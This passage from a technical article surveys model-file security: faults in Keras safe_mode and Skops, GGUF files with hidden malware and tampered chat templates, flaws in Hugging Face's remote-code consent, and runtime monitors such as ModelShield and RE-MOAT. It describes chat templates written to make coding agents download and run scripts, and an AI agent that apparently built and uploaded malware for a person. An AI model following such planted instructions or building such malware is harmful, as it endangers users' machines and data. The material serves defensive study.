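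| TensorFlow | Training checkpoints | SavedModel |
| PyTorch | Weights-only loading | Unrestricted pickle |
| scikit-learn | Skops; ONNX | Pickle and related formats |
| XGBoost | JSON or its binary equivalent | Pickle with training settings |

Three of the seven methods in the middle column store only weights, so the user has to find trustworthy code for the model. XGBoost's JSON format restores a whole model without this problem. Every XGBoost model has the same basic structure and the library already contains the code, so the file only has to supply the trees. Keras can't do this because its users expect to build networks that its developers never thought of.

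Of the five sites for sharing models, only Hugging Face documents any security measures. The other four are Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub.

Keras's `safe_mode` and Skops were the only loaders that restored a complete model and were explicitly presented as secure. Digregorio and colleagues therefore read the source code of both, looking for ways a file could run code chosen by the file's author.

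### Six faults and their fixes

They found six, three in each library. Before this study, the public vulnerability database had no entry for the `.keras` format or `safe_mode`, and only one for Skops. All six faults now have entries and fixes:

| Library | Kind of fault | Fix | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | Too little validation of names | Allowlist of modules | 3.9 |
| Keras | Reuse of permitted internal functions | Type check, plus a denylist of some functions | 3.11.0 |
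| Keras | `safe_mode` ignored for older HDF5 models | `safe_mode` extended to that format | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | Check and loader used different fields, for methods | Fields must match the real object, and the user also reviews the method's name | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | Check and loader used different fields, for operators | The unused field must have its one correct value | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | Silent use of pickle for files in another format | The user must explicitly allow pickle | 0.13.0 |

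The first two show how hard it is to choose the right unit for an allowlist. Keras originally did little to check what a name in `config.json` referred to. The first fix limited names to a small set of trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. But a module contains many functions, and some of Keras's internal ones were never meant for use by a model file, including one that could turn off `safe_mode`.

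The second fix checks each object as well as its module, so an object that Keras fetches from a permitted module must now also belong to a type that Keras designed for saving. According to Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, version 3.11.0 also applies `safe_mode` before reading any configuration from the file, and the configuration can no longer change the setting. Trail of Bits reviewed imports individually for Fickling, which takes more work but avoids the broader mistake of approving a function merely because of its module.

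The third Keras fault and the last Skops fault both come from support for older formats. In Keras, a user could load an HDF5 model with `safe_mode=True` and get no protection or warning. The documentation said the setting applied only to the newer format, but a user who has typed `safe_mode=True` is unlikely to check. The Skops fault was in a tool that produces documentation for a model, which someone might reasonably run before deciding whether to load the model.

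### When the check and the loader disagree

The two remaining Skops faults matter most for anyone who audits a representation of a model. In both, the check read some fields of a record while the loader acted on others. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker could use this mismatch to hide what a file would run behind a short, misleading list of types, so that a user could review every entry correctly and still be attacked.

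The condition that failed can be written down. For a file *f*, let *R*(*f*) be the names that the user reviews, *T* the names trusted by default, and *L*(*f*) the names that the loader actually looks up and uses. The review covers the loading only if, for every possible file,

*L*(*f*) ⊆ *R*(*f*) ∪ *T*

If even one name is in *L*(*f*) but in neither of the other sets, the user has approved a description that does not match the file. Auditing a representation is therefore useful only to the extent that the representation matches what the loader executes. The parser differentials that DITTO avoids also break this condition, but they arise between a scanner and a framework that are separate programs. In this case, the same developers wrote the check and the loader in one library, and the two still interpreted a few lines of JSON differently.

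The problem came back in a similar form when Skops loaded NumPy's random number generators, and version 0.15 fixed it, according to the changelog. The loader called a callable named in the file, while `get_untrusted_types` reported nothing untrusted. Version 0.6 had already fixed a problem with checking the same kind of object.

Old files make agreement harder to maintain. Each `.skops` file has a protocol number, which determines the version of the code that checks and rebuilds it. If the developers correct only the newest check, a file with an older number is still checked by the uncorrected code. Since Skops 0.15, their internal rules have required them to copy every such fix to all older versions.

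A more reliable design would resolve each name once and use that value for both the check and the call. Developers could also test whether the list shown to the user matches the names the loader looks up, by recording every lookup while it reads a large number of altered files. This test must run in a sandbox. It can't prove that the two always agree, but it would probably find mistakes like these.

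Agreement about names also doesn't cover the data inside an approved object. Skops used to trust scikit-learn's decision trees by default, although it doesn't check the numbers that link one node of a tree to the next. Bad numbers could make scikit-learn read outside its memory and crash during a prediction. Since version 0.15, Skops has required users to approve these types themselves. Random forests, among the most common scikit-learn models, are made of such trees, so many harmless files will now produce a warning.

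### Google and Keras on the status of `safe_mode`

Digregorio and colleagues first reported the ignored HDF5 setting to Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports for Keras. The team declined to fix it and marked it infeasible. It wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more, a view it had reached while dealing with the previous fault. It conceded that the setting's name might be poor, and said a truly safe mode for this wasn't possible in Python because "models are code".

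A security boundary is a line that developers commit to defending, so any way to bypass it counts as a vulnerability. Google's team was withdrawing that commitment, but added that it didn't speak for Keras's developers. The researchers then contacted those developers, who accepted the report and extended `safe_mode` to HDF5 models.

These decisions are compatible, because Keras's developers can keep closing gaps without promising that none remain. The January 2026 release notes in NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2* list another change to `safe_mode` under security fixes. Google's position is the safer one for users to plan around. `safe_mode` should stay on, and an untrusted model should still go in a sandbox.

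### What practitioners expected

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 62 people, recruited through social media and direct contact, to find out whether names such as `safe_mode` affect people's judgement. They analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. They didn't reveal that the survey was about security. Participants saw four short loading scripts, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

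| Script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

People were right to prefer `safe_mode=True`, because Keras runs bytecode from the file by design when the setting is off. Worryingly, only eight people still saw a risk of code execution with it on. They were four of the nine cybersecurity specialists and just four of the other 44 people.

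With the protection off, the PyTorch script worried far fewer people than the Keras one, even though it loads an unrestricted pickle. `safe_mode=False` sounds like a warning and `weights_only=False` doesn't, which may explain much of the difference. The sample is small and not random, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. But the same people rated both versions of each script, and the increase in concern for Keras is far too large to be chance.

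Of the 53, 39 (74%) also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site such as Hugging Face that has built-in scanners. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that demonstrated the six faults they had found, several weeks after the faults became public. The site labelled the two files that exploited the mismatch in Skops "Safe", because none of its scanners supported the format. It labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they had a Lambda layer that did nothing. A label such as "not scanned" would have been more accurate for the Skops files and wouldn't have needed a better scanner. Hugging Face may have improved its scanners since.

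### Keras advisories since the study

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one entry for 2024, seven for 2025 and eleven for 2026, excluding duplicates. The increase may only mean that more people are looking for faults, and some entries concern features other than loading, such as unpacking downloaded archives. Several of the entries about loading describe faults that earlier fixes did not cover.

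One group of vulnerabilities involves layers that load another model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025) describes a layer that wraps a PyTorch model and could run code despite `safe_mode`, in Keras versions from 3.11.0 up to but not including 3.11.3. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer that could load an external TensorFlow SavedModel despite `safe_mode`. The SavedModel's graph, including any operators that access files or networks, would then run during predictions. Keras 3.13.2 applied `safe_mode` to that layer.

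Other faults arise when a program rebuilds layers without going through `load_model`, the function that normally turns `safe_mode` on. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), version 3.14.0 treated an unset `safe_mode` as off and so accepted Lambda layers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) records a similar gap in version 3.15.0, again in the PyTorch wrapper. Developers who handle untrusted models should therefore avoid Keras's lower-level functions for rebuilding layers, or turn `safe_mode` on explicitly when calling them.

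Some faults let a model read files without running any code. In one, an ordinary Keras layer that converts words to numbers loaded its vocabulary from a location given in the JSON, which could be a private file or a network address. A check of names alone would have missed this, because the danger was in the argument to a legitimate class.

The weights file can cause the same trouble, because HDF5 lets one file refer to data stored in another, and Keras followed such references when it loaded weights. Private data could then end up in the model's weights, and somebody might recover it from predictions or a saved copy. Keras 3.13.2 blocked external links, but GitLab lists a second HDF5 feature that had the same effect in versions up to 3.13.2, and functions that still followed links in versions up to 3.14.0. `safe_mode` doesn't cover weight loading, and an auditor who examines only `config.json`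 won't see the references.

Fixes also take time to reach users. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out in March 2025 with important security fixes. That version was downloaded most, but the next two, both from 2023, had 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Many of these downloads probably came from automated systems, so the counts don't show how many people were using old versions. They are still a good reason for an organization to check which version of Keras its programs install before it relies on any of these protections.

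## GGUF files and repository code: what lies outside the graph

GGUF is a common format for language models that people run on their own computers, with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Like a safetensors file, a GGUF file contains no Python code and no operators, but it usually contains a small script that the runtime applies to every conversation. Runtimes also ignore any bytes in the file that they don't need. In November 2026 a researcher reported that attackers on Hugging Face had used both the script and the ignored bytes.

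### The parts of a GGUF file

Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, describes the layout of a GGUF file. The header begins with the letters GGUF and gives the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata is a list of named values, which can be numbers, true-or-false values, text or arrays. A tensor table then lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. The file ends with the tensor data, which is the weights themselves.

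Stored as GGUF, the layer `relu(x @ W + b)` would look roughly like this, with the addition of the chat template that a language model would need:

```
header     "GGUF", version 3, 2 tensors, 3 metadata entries
metadata   general.architecture    = "toy"
           general.alignment       = 32
           tokenizer.chat_template = (a short script)
tensors    W : float32 [784, 10]   offset 0
           b : float32 [10]        offset 31360
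data       31,360 bytes for W, then 40 bytes for b
```

The GGUF file doesn't contain the multiplication, the addition or `relu`. The runtime reads the architecture's name from the file, here `toy` but usually something like `llama`, and uses its own code for that kind of network. The specification mentions storing a computational graph in the file only as a future extension. For now, the file has no operators for an auditor to check, and it can't require a native operator library as an ONNX graph can.

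The metadata is less restricted, since anyone can add entries under their own prefix. This lets people store new information without breaking older programs, but it also means that a tool that supports only the standard entries will find entries it can't interpret in some harmless files.

### Where the weights end

The tensor table determines which bytes belong to the model. If the data section starts at byte *D* of the file, and tensor *i* has offset *oᵢ* and length *sᵢ*, then

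*end* = *D* + max(*oᵢ* + *sᵢ*)

The formula takes the maximum because the last tensor in the table may not be the last one in the data. If the data section of the toy file starts at byte 512, `b` ends at 512 + 31,360 + 40 = 31,912. Offsets are multiples of 32, so the program that writes the file may add 24 zero bytes to round the length up to 31,936. Any bytes after that aren't part of the model.

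Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that runtimes such as llama.cpp read only the ranges that the file declares. Bytes outside those ranges don't change how the model loads or answers, and no runtime warns about them. The safetensors loader avoids this problem by rejecting any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly. GGUF runtimes could apply a similar test with one subtraction after reading the tensor table.

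Suppose an auditor translates the toy file into ONNX or StableHLO. The translator copies `W` and `b`, and takes the three operations from its own description of the architecture. No operator uses the chat template, and the extra bytes have no name or shape, so neither appears in the translated graph. A proof that the graph keeps users' data separate and never opens a file would therefore not cover the template or the extra bytes.

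Such a proof would be more useful if the user ran the translated graph, but most people would load the original GGUF file instead. Even someone who ran the translated graph would need a chat template to talk to the model, and would probably take it from the same repository.

### What a chat template can do

A chat program stores a conversation as separate messages, and the chat template converts them into the single run of text that a language model reads. The template is a program written in Jinja, a small language for filling in text, with loops and conditions. A typical template goes through the messages in order and writes each one after a marker showing who is speaking. Many templates also insert a default instruction to the model, which the user may never see.

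Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template in a separate file, so switching from GGUF to safetensors doesn't remove the need to check it.

According to Düzgün, C++ runtimes process templates in a restricted engine without Python, so the usual ways of reaching the operating system from Jinja fail. In Python, Hugging Face's transformers library sandboxes templates, but some inference servers use Jinja without a sandbox, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

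Even in a restricted engine, a template controls part of what the language model reads. It can add an instruction that may lead the model to give the user bad advice or, if the model works as an agent, to run a command. The template's effect depends on how the model responds, much as the effect of an external call depends on code outside the file, so an auditor can establish what text the template would add but not whether the model would follow it.

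An auditor can usually judge a template from its text alone, because all the fixed wording is visible and a template has no obvious reason to contain an instruction to run a command. The auditor can also compare the template with the one the model's original developer published, then read the lines that differ. A difference doesn't prove malice, because people who convert models sometimes correct mistakes in the template.

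Reading a template is more reliable than testing it in a few conversations, because a template can have a condition that depends on the user's message and may behave normally until a certain phrase appears. Düzgün cites a laboratory study by Fogel and colleagues that tested such templates on 18 models and four runtimes. Templates are short, so an auditor can read every condition and work out its purpose.

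### The scan of November 2026

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and published the results the next day. Faisal reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) that 226,310 of them had GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. The scan also parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

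Five repositories, from two accounts, were malicious. In two, the model file carried an unrelated Windows program after the last tensor, and the chat template was written to get users to start it. In the other three, the template was written to make coding agents download and run a script. Loading any of these models did nothing by itself. A person had to run a command that the model printed, or an agent with permission to run commands had to follow the instruction.

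The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November, and Faisal gives a later count of 2,807. Düzgün describes the downloads as victims in the report's title, but says in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), KIberblick objects to the title and points out that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

These figures come from one researcher's project, Malspark, which also makes the scanner. Most news reports repeat them, but KIberblick, a German news site, checked a few details. It confirmed through Hugging Face's API that all five repositories were disabled by 29 November. Faisal says they were disabled for breaching Hugging Face's content policy. By comparing cryptographic hashes, without downloading the model, KIberblick also found that a copy of one model was still available from Ollama's public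 library on that date.

Five in 226,310 is about 2 per 100,000. Ali and Case found 39 per 100,000 among recent uploads, but the two rates aren't comparable because Düzgün counted repositories and looked mainly for tampered templates and hidden data. Nobody has measured how many malicious GGUF files the scan missed. A GGUF scanner that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of these repositories would raise about 226 false alarms, against five real ones.

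A model file can change after an organization approves it. The two files with a hidden program had harmless templates when they were uploaded on 22 and 24 November, but the uploader replaced the templates on 26 November. An auditor who had read only the template on the 25th would have approved the model, and an automatic update would then have fetched the new version. The auditor should therefore record the file's hash and approve only that version. Checking the file's length would have revealed the hidden program from the first day, because it was already in the file.

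Users can't rely on Hugging Face's malware scan alone because, according to KIberblick, it covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger.

### Python code beside the weights

A model repository can also contain Python files. Hugging Face's main libraries include code for most popular kinds of network, but someone who invents a new kind has to supply the code. The configuration file then names a Python file in the repository, and the library imports it to build the model. The weights may be in safetensors, so a user who chose that format for safety could still run a stranger's code.

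The libraries therefore require the user's consent before running a repository's code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how this works in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators. If a repository needs its own code, loading stops with an error that names the file the user should inspect. The user can then load the model again with `trust_remote_code=True`.

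This is easier to audit than a pickle file in one respect, because the repository contains the called code as readable source. But that code is unrestricted Python and may be long. A user who turns on the setting approves all the code the library loads, whether or not they have read it.

In November 2026 JFrog found a campaign that relied on users allowing a repository's Python code to run. ThreatRoundup reports that on 24 November a new account published a purported version of Meta's Llama language model, with code that stole passwords and keys from the machine that loaded it. The repository also included malicious pickle files and a malicious chat template. PyTorch's weights-only loading blocks those pickle files, and the sandbox in transformers blocks the template, so the Python code was the part most likely to work against a user with up-to-date software.

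Five hours later the account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Pickle scanners and tools that lift graphs have nothing to examine in such a repository. An automatic gate that treats "no model file found" as a pass would accept the repository.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the files under the direction of an unidentified person. If so, repeating the campaign under another name would take little work.

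### Flaws in the opt-in

The setting protects users only if the library always checks it before running a repository's code. In 2026 researchers reported several cases in which the library didn't check it first.

Zaban and Shani found that the diffusers library checked for custom code while downloading a model but decided what code to load in a later step. If the later step found code that the check had missed, the library ran it without the user's consent. Five variants of this flaw appear under three vulnerability numbers. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) covers one in which the files could change after the check. Hugging Face fixed all five in version 0.38.0, released at the end of April, by moving the check to the place where the library loads the code. Skops had a similar mismatch between its check and its loader.

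The transformers library had a similar problem. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), a model's configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code without warning, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, estimates that there were 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in six months. The number of machines at risk was much smaller, because many of those downloads were probably automatic and the flaw worked only on systems with the additional `kernels` package.

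Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, which requires explicit consent before loading such code. SiliconANGLE lists versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x as affected, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Updating to 5.3.0 fixes the flaw in either case.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records another flaw, in version 5.2.0 of transformers. When a user loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, the repository's configuration could override the user's refusal to run its code. The model's author could therefore make a decision that the library was supposed to leave to the user.

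Zaban and Shani also reported a flaw in transformers that affects users who have agreed to run a repository's code. The code could change after the library first accessed the repository but before it fetched the Python file. The library prints a warning when this happens but runs the new code anyway. Users can prevent this by specifying an exact revision of the repository, so that they run the same code they read.

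The configuration flaw in transformers is the most awkward for an auditor because the code came from a different repository. An auditor could have read every Python file next to the weights, or confirmed that there were none, and still missed that code. An audit therefore has to include the configuration file and follow any reference to another repository. Loading the model on a machine without internet access adds some protection, since the library can't fetch code that the auditor hasn't already downloaded.

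### Accounting for every byte, or rebuilding the file

Both November campaigns put something harmful in a part of the download that a check of tensors and operators would leave out. An auditor who wants to approve the original download has to account for every byte of the model file and every file in the repository:

| Part of the download | Kept in a graph translation | What the auditor has to do |
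|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Confirm that the tensors fit inside the file without overlapping |
| Padding | No | Confirm that it is short and contains only zeros |
| Chat template | No | Read it, or compare it with a trusted copy |
| Other metadata | Partly | Accept known entries and look up the rest |
| Bytes after the farthest tensor | No | Refuse the file, or remove them |
| Configuration files | Partly | Find every name that refers to code or to another repository |
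| Python files | No | Read them, or leave them out |
| Anything else | No | Identify it, or leave it out |

The alternative is to use a tool that reads the parts of the file it understands and writes them to a new file, which the user runs instead of the original. Security companies use the same method on office documents and call it content disarm and reconstruction. The tool doesn't need to recognise an attack. The hidden Windows programs would be left out of a rebuilt GGUF file because they aren't part of any tensor.

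Düzgün published a tool called gguf-radar along with the scan. It checks a GGUF file's chat template and looks for hidden data without running anything. It can then write a clean copy with the weights unchanged. Düzgün describes four places in a GGUF file where data can hide, two of them seen only in the laboratory, and the tool is meant to clean all four.

No one has published error rates for gguf-radar. KIberblick hadn't tested it and advises users to read its code first and run it in isolation, which is sensible because the repository was two days old.

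A rebuilding tool can easily remove extra bytes, but it can't drop the chat template, because a language model needs it. ThreatRoundup recommends replacing the model's template with a reviewed one from a separate file, and a company that uses only a few families of models could keep one reviewed template for each. Unfamiliar metadata is harder to handle, because a strict tool that drops it might break a model that needs a new setting. The rebuilt file also has a different hash from the original, so the organization has to record the new hash.

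Rebuilding doesn't make the weights themselves trustworthy. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights. A copy with identical weights would preserve that malware. It can't run until another program extracts it, so removing unknown scripts and code still helps.

An organization can rebuild a whole repository in much the same way. It copies the safetensors weights and the vocabulary into an internal repository, writes a new configuration file containing only settings it understands, and loads the model with the library's own code. This works for any architecture the library already supports. A new architecture still needs its developer's Python file, which somebody has to read before the organization copies it.

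## ModelShield: watching the model run instead

Reading code takes time, and even a complete reading of a model file doesn't show what its external calls do. An organization can instead run the model on an isolated machine and record what happens. In the `TextReader` example, none of the four lifted lines opened a file, but a recording of the same load would show `notes.txt` being opened, because the recording covers the library's code as well as the file's own instructions.

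But a recording covers only one run. In slides comparing the two methods, the computer scientist Michael Ernst describes static analysis as conservative and dynamic analysis, which observes a program while it runs, as precise. The tradeoff is that dynamic results may not hold for future runs.

Ali and Case built ModelShield, a runtime monitor for 17 machine learning frameworks and 36 file formats. It reports a model as malicious only if it observes the model doing something harmful.

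### From a framework call to a system call

A program that wants to open a file, contact a server or start another program has to ask the operating system, and each such request is a system call. Recording system calls is fairly easy. It's harder to tell which ones the model caused, because a single use of `torch.load` can produce thousands, most of them from PyTorch and the libraries it depends on. ModelShield works in five steps:

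1. It identifies the file's format and prepares an input of the right kind, such as a random image for a vision model or a sequence of tokens for a language model.
2. It loads and runs the model in a separate process, with limits on processor time, memory and the number of further processes. In that process, wrappers around the framework's loading and prediction functions mark when each call begins.
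3. Small eBPF programs in the kernel record the system calls.
4. ModelShield assigns each system call to the framework call that caused it, and so to loading or to inference, the phase in which the model makes predictions.
5. It compares the system calls from each phase with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour.

eBPF appeared earlier as an example of code that a verifier checks before it runs. Here it does the monitoring. As *eBPF Documentation* explains, an eBPF program runs whenever the kernel passes a chosen point, such as a system call.

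The wrappers and the eBPF programs share a table. Suppose thread 4012 calls `torch.load`. The wrapper first writes "thread 4012: call 7, loading" in the table. When thread 4012 opens a file, the eBPF program looks up the thread and adds "call 7, loading" to its record of the event. If the thread starts a new process, that process gets a copy of the entry, so ModelShield can still trace the new process's actions back to the model.

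### Patterns of behaviour

A single system call rarely shows malice, since harmless software also reads system files and opens network connections. Each pattern is therefore a sequence of steps. One pattern for theft matches only if the model opens a file containing a private key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data over that same connection. ModelShield also compares the amount of data read with the amount sent. Base64, a common text encoding, makes data a third longer, so reading 3,000 bytes and then sending 4,000 would fit the pattern.

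The patterns are a denylist of behaviours instead of function names. This should make the list easier to maintain, because Python's many functions for starting a program all end in the same few system calls. Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 29 published attack variants designed to get past static scanners. It caught all 29, since the variants change how a file hides its code but not what the code does to the machine. Of the 25 variants that used pickle, the best static tool, ModelAudit, caught 19. Ali and Case had given those 25 files code that read a private key, so each file was certain to do something ModelShield could observe.

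A list of behaviours can still have gaps. To look for them, the researchers gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the recordings of 10,000 Hugging Face models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one malicious model, and the researchers added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, including one with high confidence.

### The scan of 145,000 models

The main test covered models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on Alibaba's ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. *The Model Is the Malware*, Ali and Case's abstract for the security conference DEF CON, reports that every detection was confirmed manually.

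Two of the 41 were real malware. One gave a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Its weights file was 10.2 kB, but a genuine copy of the model needs about 300 MB, so a simple file-size check would also have raised suspicion. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

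The researchers counted 22 models that acted during loading and 19 that acted during inference. The split is inexact, because they list the command-line attack under inference although their own recording shows it starting during loading. Still, a monitor that covers only loading would probably miss a large share of such models.

They then ran four static scanners on the same 41 models:

| Tool | Flagged, of 41 | Share | Median seconds per model |
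|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% | 2.33 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% | 0.07 |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% | 0.06 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% | 2.45 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 100% | 12.34 |

ModelShield's 100% is guaranteed, because the 41 models in the comparison are the ones it detected. The comparison shows what the static tools missed among these models, but not what ModelShield missed.

The sample is also unusually hard for static scanners. Of the 41 repositories, 24 have "bypass" in their names, and several names identify ModelScan or PickleScan as the target. One account uploaded nine of them. Most seem to be demonstrations by people looking for gaps in scanners, and 35 had no downloads when ModelShield found them. Scanners will score lower on files written to defeat them than on ordinary malicious files, so the 29% and 56% probably understate their general detection rates, though they do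 show what a determined attacker can do.

ModelAudit missed three pickle files because it hung on them without giving a result. Fickling flagged every pickle file, so the two tools together would have caught all 41. The evidence was in the files, and someone willing to tolerate the false alarms could have found it without running the models.

### Looking for ModelShield's own misses

To estimate what ModelShield misses, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected by hand every file that any scanner flagged. Of these 565 files, eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their malicious code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

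If ModelShield caught the same share of malicious models in the whole scan, there would have been about 66 malicious models instead of 41. This estimate is very rough because, with only eight cases, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. The count also excludes models that both methods missed.

The PickleBall files give a larger sample. ModelShield passed all 252 harmless models, which no other tool in the comparison did. It caught 47 of the 84 malicious ones, or 56%. PickleScan caught 79 and ModelAudit 82, but they also flagged 16 and 91 harmless models. The 37 misses had several causes:

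| Why ModelShield observed no attack | Files |
|---|---|
| The code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message | 23 |
| The test environment lacked a package that the code needed | 5 |
| The code was for Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux | 4 |
| The code was faulty or needed a file that wasn't there | 4 |
| The file was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |

The researchers point out that ModelShield recognised every malicious pattern it recorded. That is useful for improving the tool, but it doesn't protect a user who loads one of the files it missed. The five files with missing packages are the most worrying, because someone who wants to use a model will install whatever packages it needs, and the attack will then work. ModelShield did catch all five once the researchers had installed the packages.

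Whether the 23 files in the first row count as misses depends on the definition of malice. Most would count as misses under the stricter definition that Qin and colleagues gave DITTO's language model. Ali and Case kept the original labels for scoring, although ModelShield is meant to detect harm and these files do none.

### Payloads that leave no trace

Malicious code can also stay dormant until it receives a particular input, a certain date arrives or it runs on a certain kind of machine. A short test with a random image is unlikely to trigger it, and if it stays dormant, the recording looks the same as a harmless model's.

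A lifted file has less of this problem. A pickle file has only one execution path, so its translation includes every call, whatever the called code does. If a file passes text to `eval`, the translation includes both the call and the text, even if the text is a program that waits a month. A list of the operators in a TensorFlow graph also includes operators in branches the test input never reaches. On the PickleBall files, ModelAudit flagged at least 35 of the 37 malicious models that ModelShield missed.

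Other attacks have no effect on the machine during loading or inference. The malicious GGUF models of November 2026 needed a person or a coding agent to follow an instruction in the model's output. GGUF isn't among ModelShield's listed formats, but even a monitor that supported it would have recorded only a program reading weights and producing text. An auditor who read the chat template could have seen the instruction.

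### The cost and risk of running every model

ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download, and finishes 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. One copy can process about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, checking each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories once would take one copy nearly two years, and doing it in a day would take about 670 copies. A large website could run that many, and checking only new uploads would require far fewer. However, ModelShield skips files above 5 GB, which excludes many language models.

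Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It scanned 224,164 models in that time and found 105 more malicious ones, two of them real malware. It caught one of those two within an hour of its upload, but the model already had 126 downloads. To prevent such downloads, a website would have to hold back each model until the scan finishes.

Running a suspicious file is also dangerous. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer, an older runtime monitor, out of their PickleBench comparison because it loads the file before analysing it, which makes it unsafe to use on one's own computer. The same objection applies to ModelShield. Its limits on memory and processor time stop a model from exhausting the machine, but not from reading files or contacting a server. Ali and Case ran all their tests in isolated virtual machines with no sensitive data. Disconnecting the machine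 from the internet would be safer still, but an attack that can't reach its server may never take the steps that a pattern requires.

### RE-MOAT: an allowlist of actions

Digregorio and colleagues took the opposite approach in RE-MOAT, their 2026 runtime monitor. They describe what a harmless model does, rather than what attacks do, and treat everything else as suspicious. This suits models because the framework carries out most of the operations when a model loads or makes a prediction, so models that use the same framework behave much alike. It would not work for software in general, because programs such as web browsers and text editors do very different things.

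RE-MOAT has a separate allowlist for each framework and phase. It covers loading and inference in PyTorch and Keras, and inference in TensorFlow. To write the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked each new kind of action by hand. The lists are short, with 4 to 21 entries each and 27 different entries overall. An entry can specify a path as well as an action, so permission to read the model file doesn't extend to the user's passwords.

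Some system calls come from libraries starting up and have nothing to do with the model, so RE-MOAT imports the libraries first and begins recording just before the framework call. For example, loading one harmless PickleBall model imports a library that briefly opens a network socket. ModelTracer flagged the model for this, but RE-MOAT raised no alarm because it had already imported the library.

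In its first test, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including the TensorFlow attacks by Zhu and colleagues and others based on known faults in Keras and PyTorch. The researchers had written the allowlists without looking at any attack. While watching harmless models, they also found the Keras layer that loaded an outside SavedModel despite `safe_mode`, a problem Keras's developers already knew about.

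For a larger test, the researchers loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face without running inference. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, all of them malicious. The absence of false alarms suggests a false-positive rate below 0.004%, far lower than any rate demonstrated for a pickle scanner. It is also well under the rate of about 0.04% at which half of a scanner's alarms would be real. The test left out another 10,815 files because they needed packages that weren't installed, and these may be the more unusual models. Nobody checked the files that RE-MOAT passed, so the test doesn't measure the false-negative rate.

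On the PickleBall files, RE-MOAT made no errors under the researchers' own labels, which treat code that only prints a message as harmless. Under the original labels, it missed 21 of 80 malicious files, or 26.2%. That is still better than ModelShield's 37 of 84, partly because the researchers installed all the necessary packages and left out three Windows attacks. An allowlist probably helps too, because four of the files ModelShield missed wrote a small file somewhere unimportant, which matches no attack pattern but isn't something a model needs to do.

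The disadvantage is that the lists need maintenance, since a new version of a framework may do something harmless that isn't on them. An experienced analyst takes between ten minutes and three hours to check a new action. That seems manageable for 27 entries, and the lists needed no changes across the framework versions tested. RE-MOAT has no defence against models that behave differently when they are being monitored, although the researchers know of no real model that does this.

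### DynaHug: learning what is normal

*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes DynaHug, a system that detects malicious models without hand-written rules. DynaHug loads PyTorch models in a container and counts how often each system call occurs. It groups models by task, such as text generation, and trains a classifier for each group on popular models that are presumably harmless. The classifier flags any model whose counts look unusual for its group.

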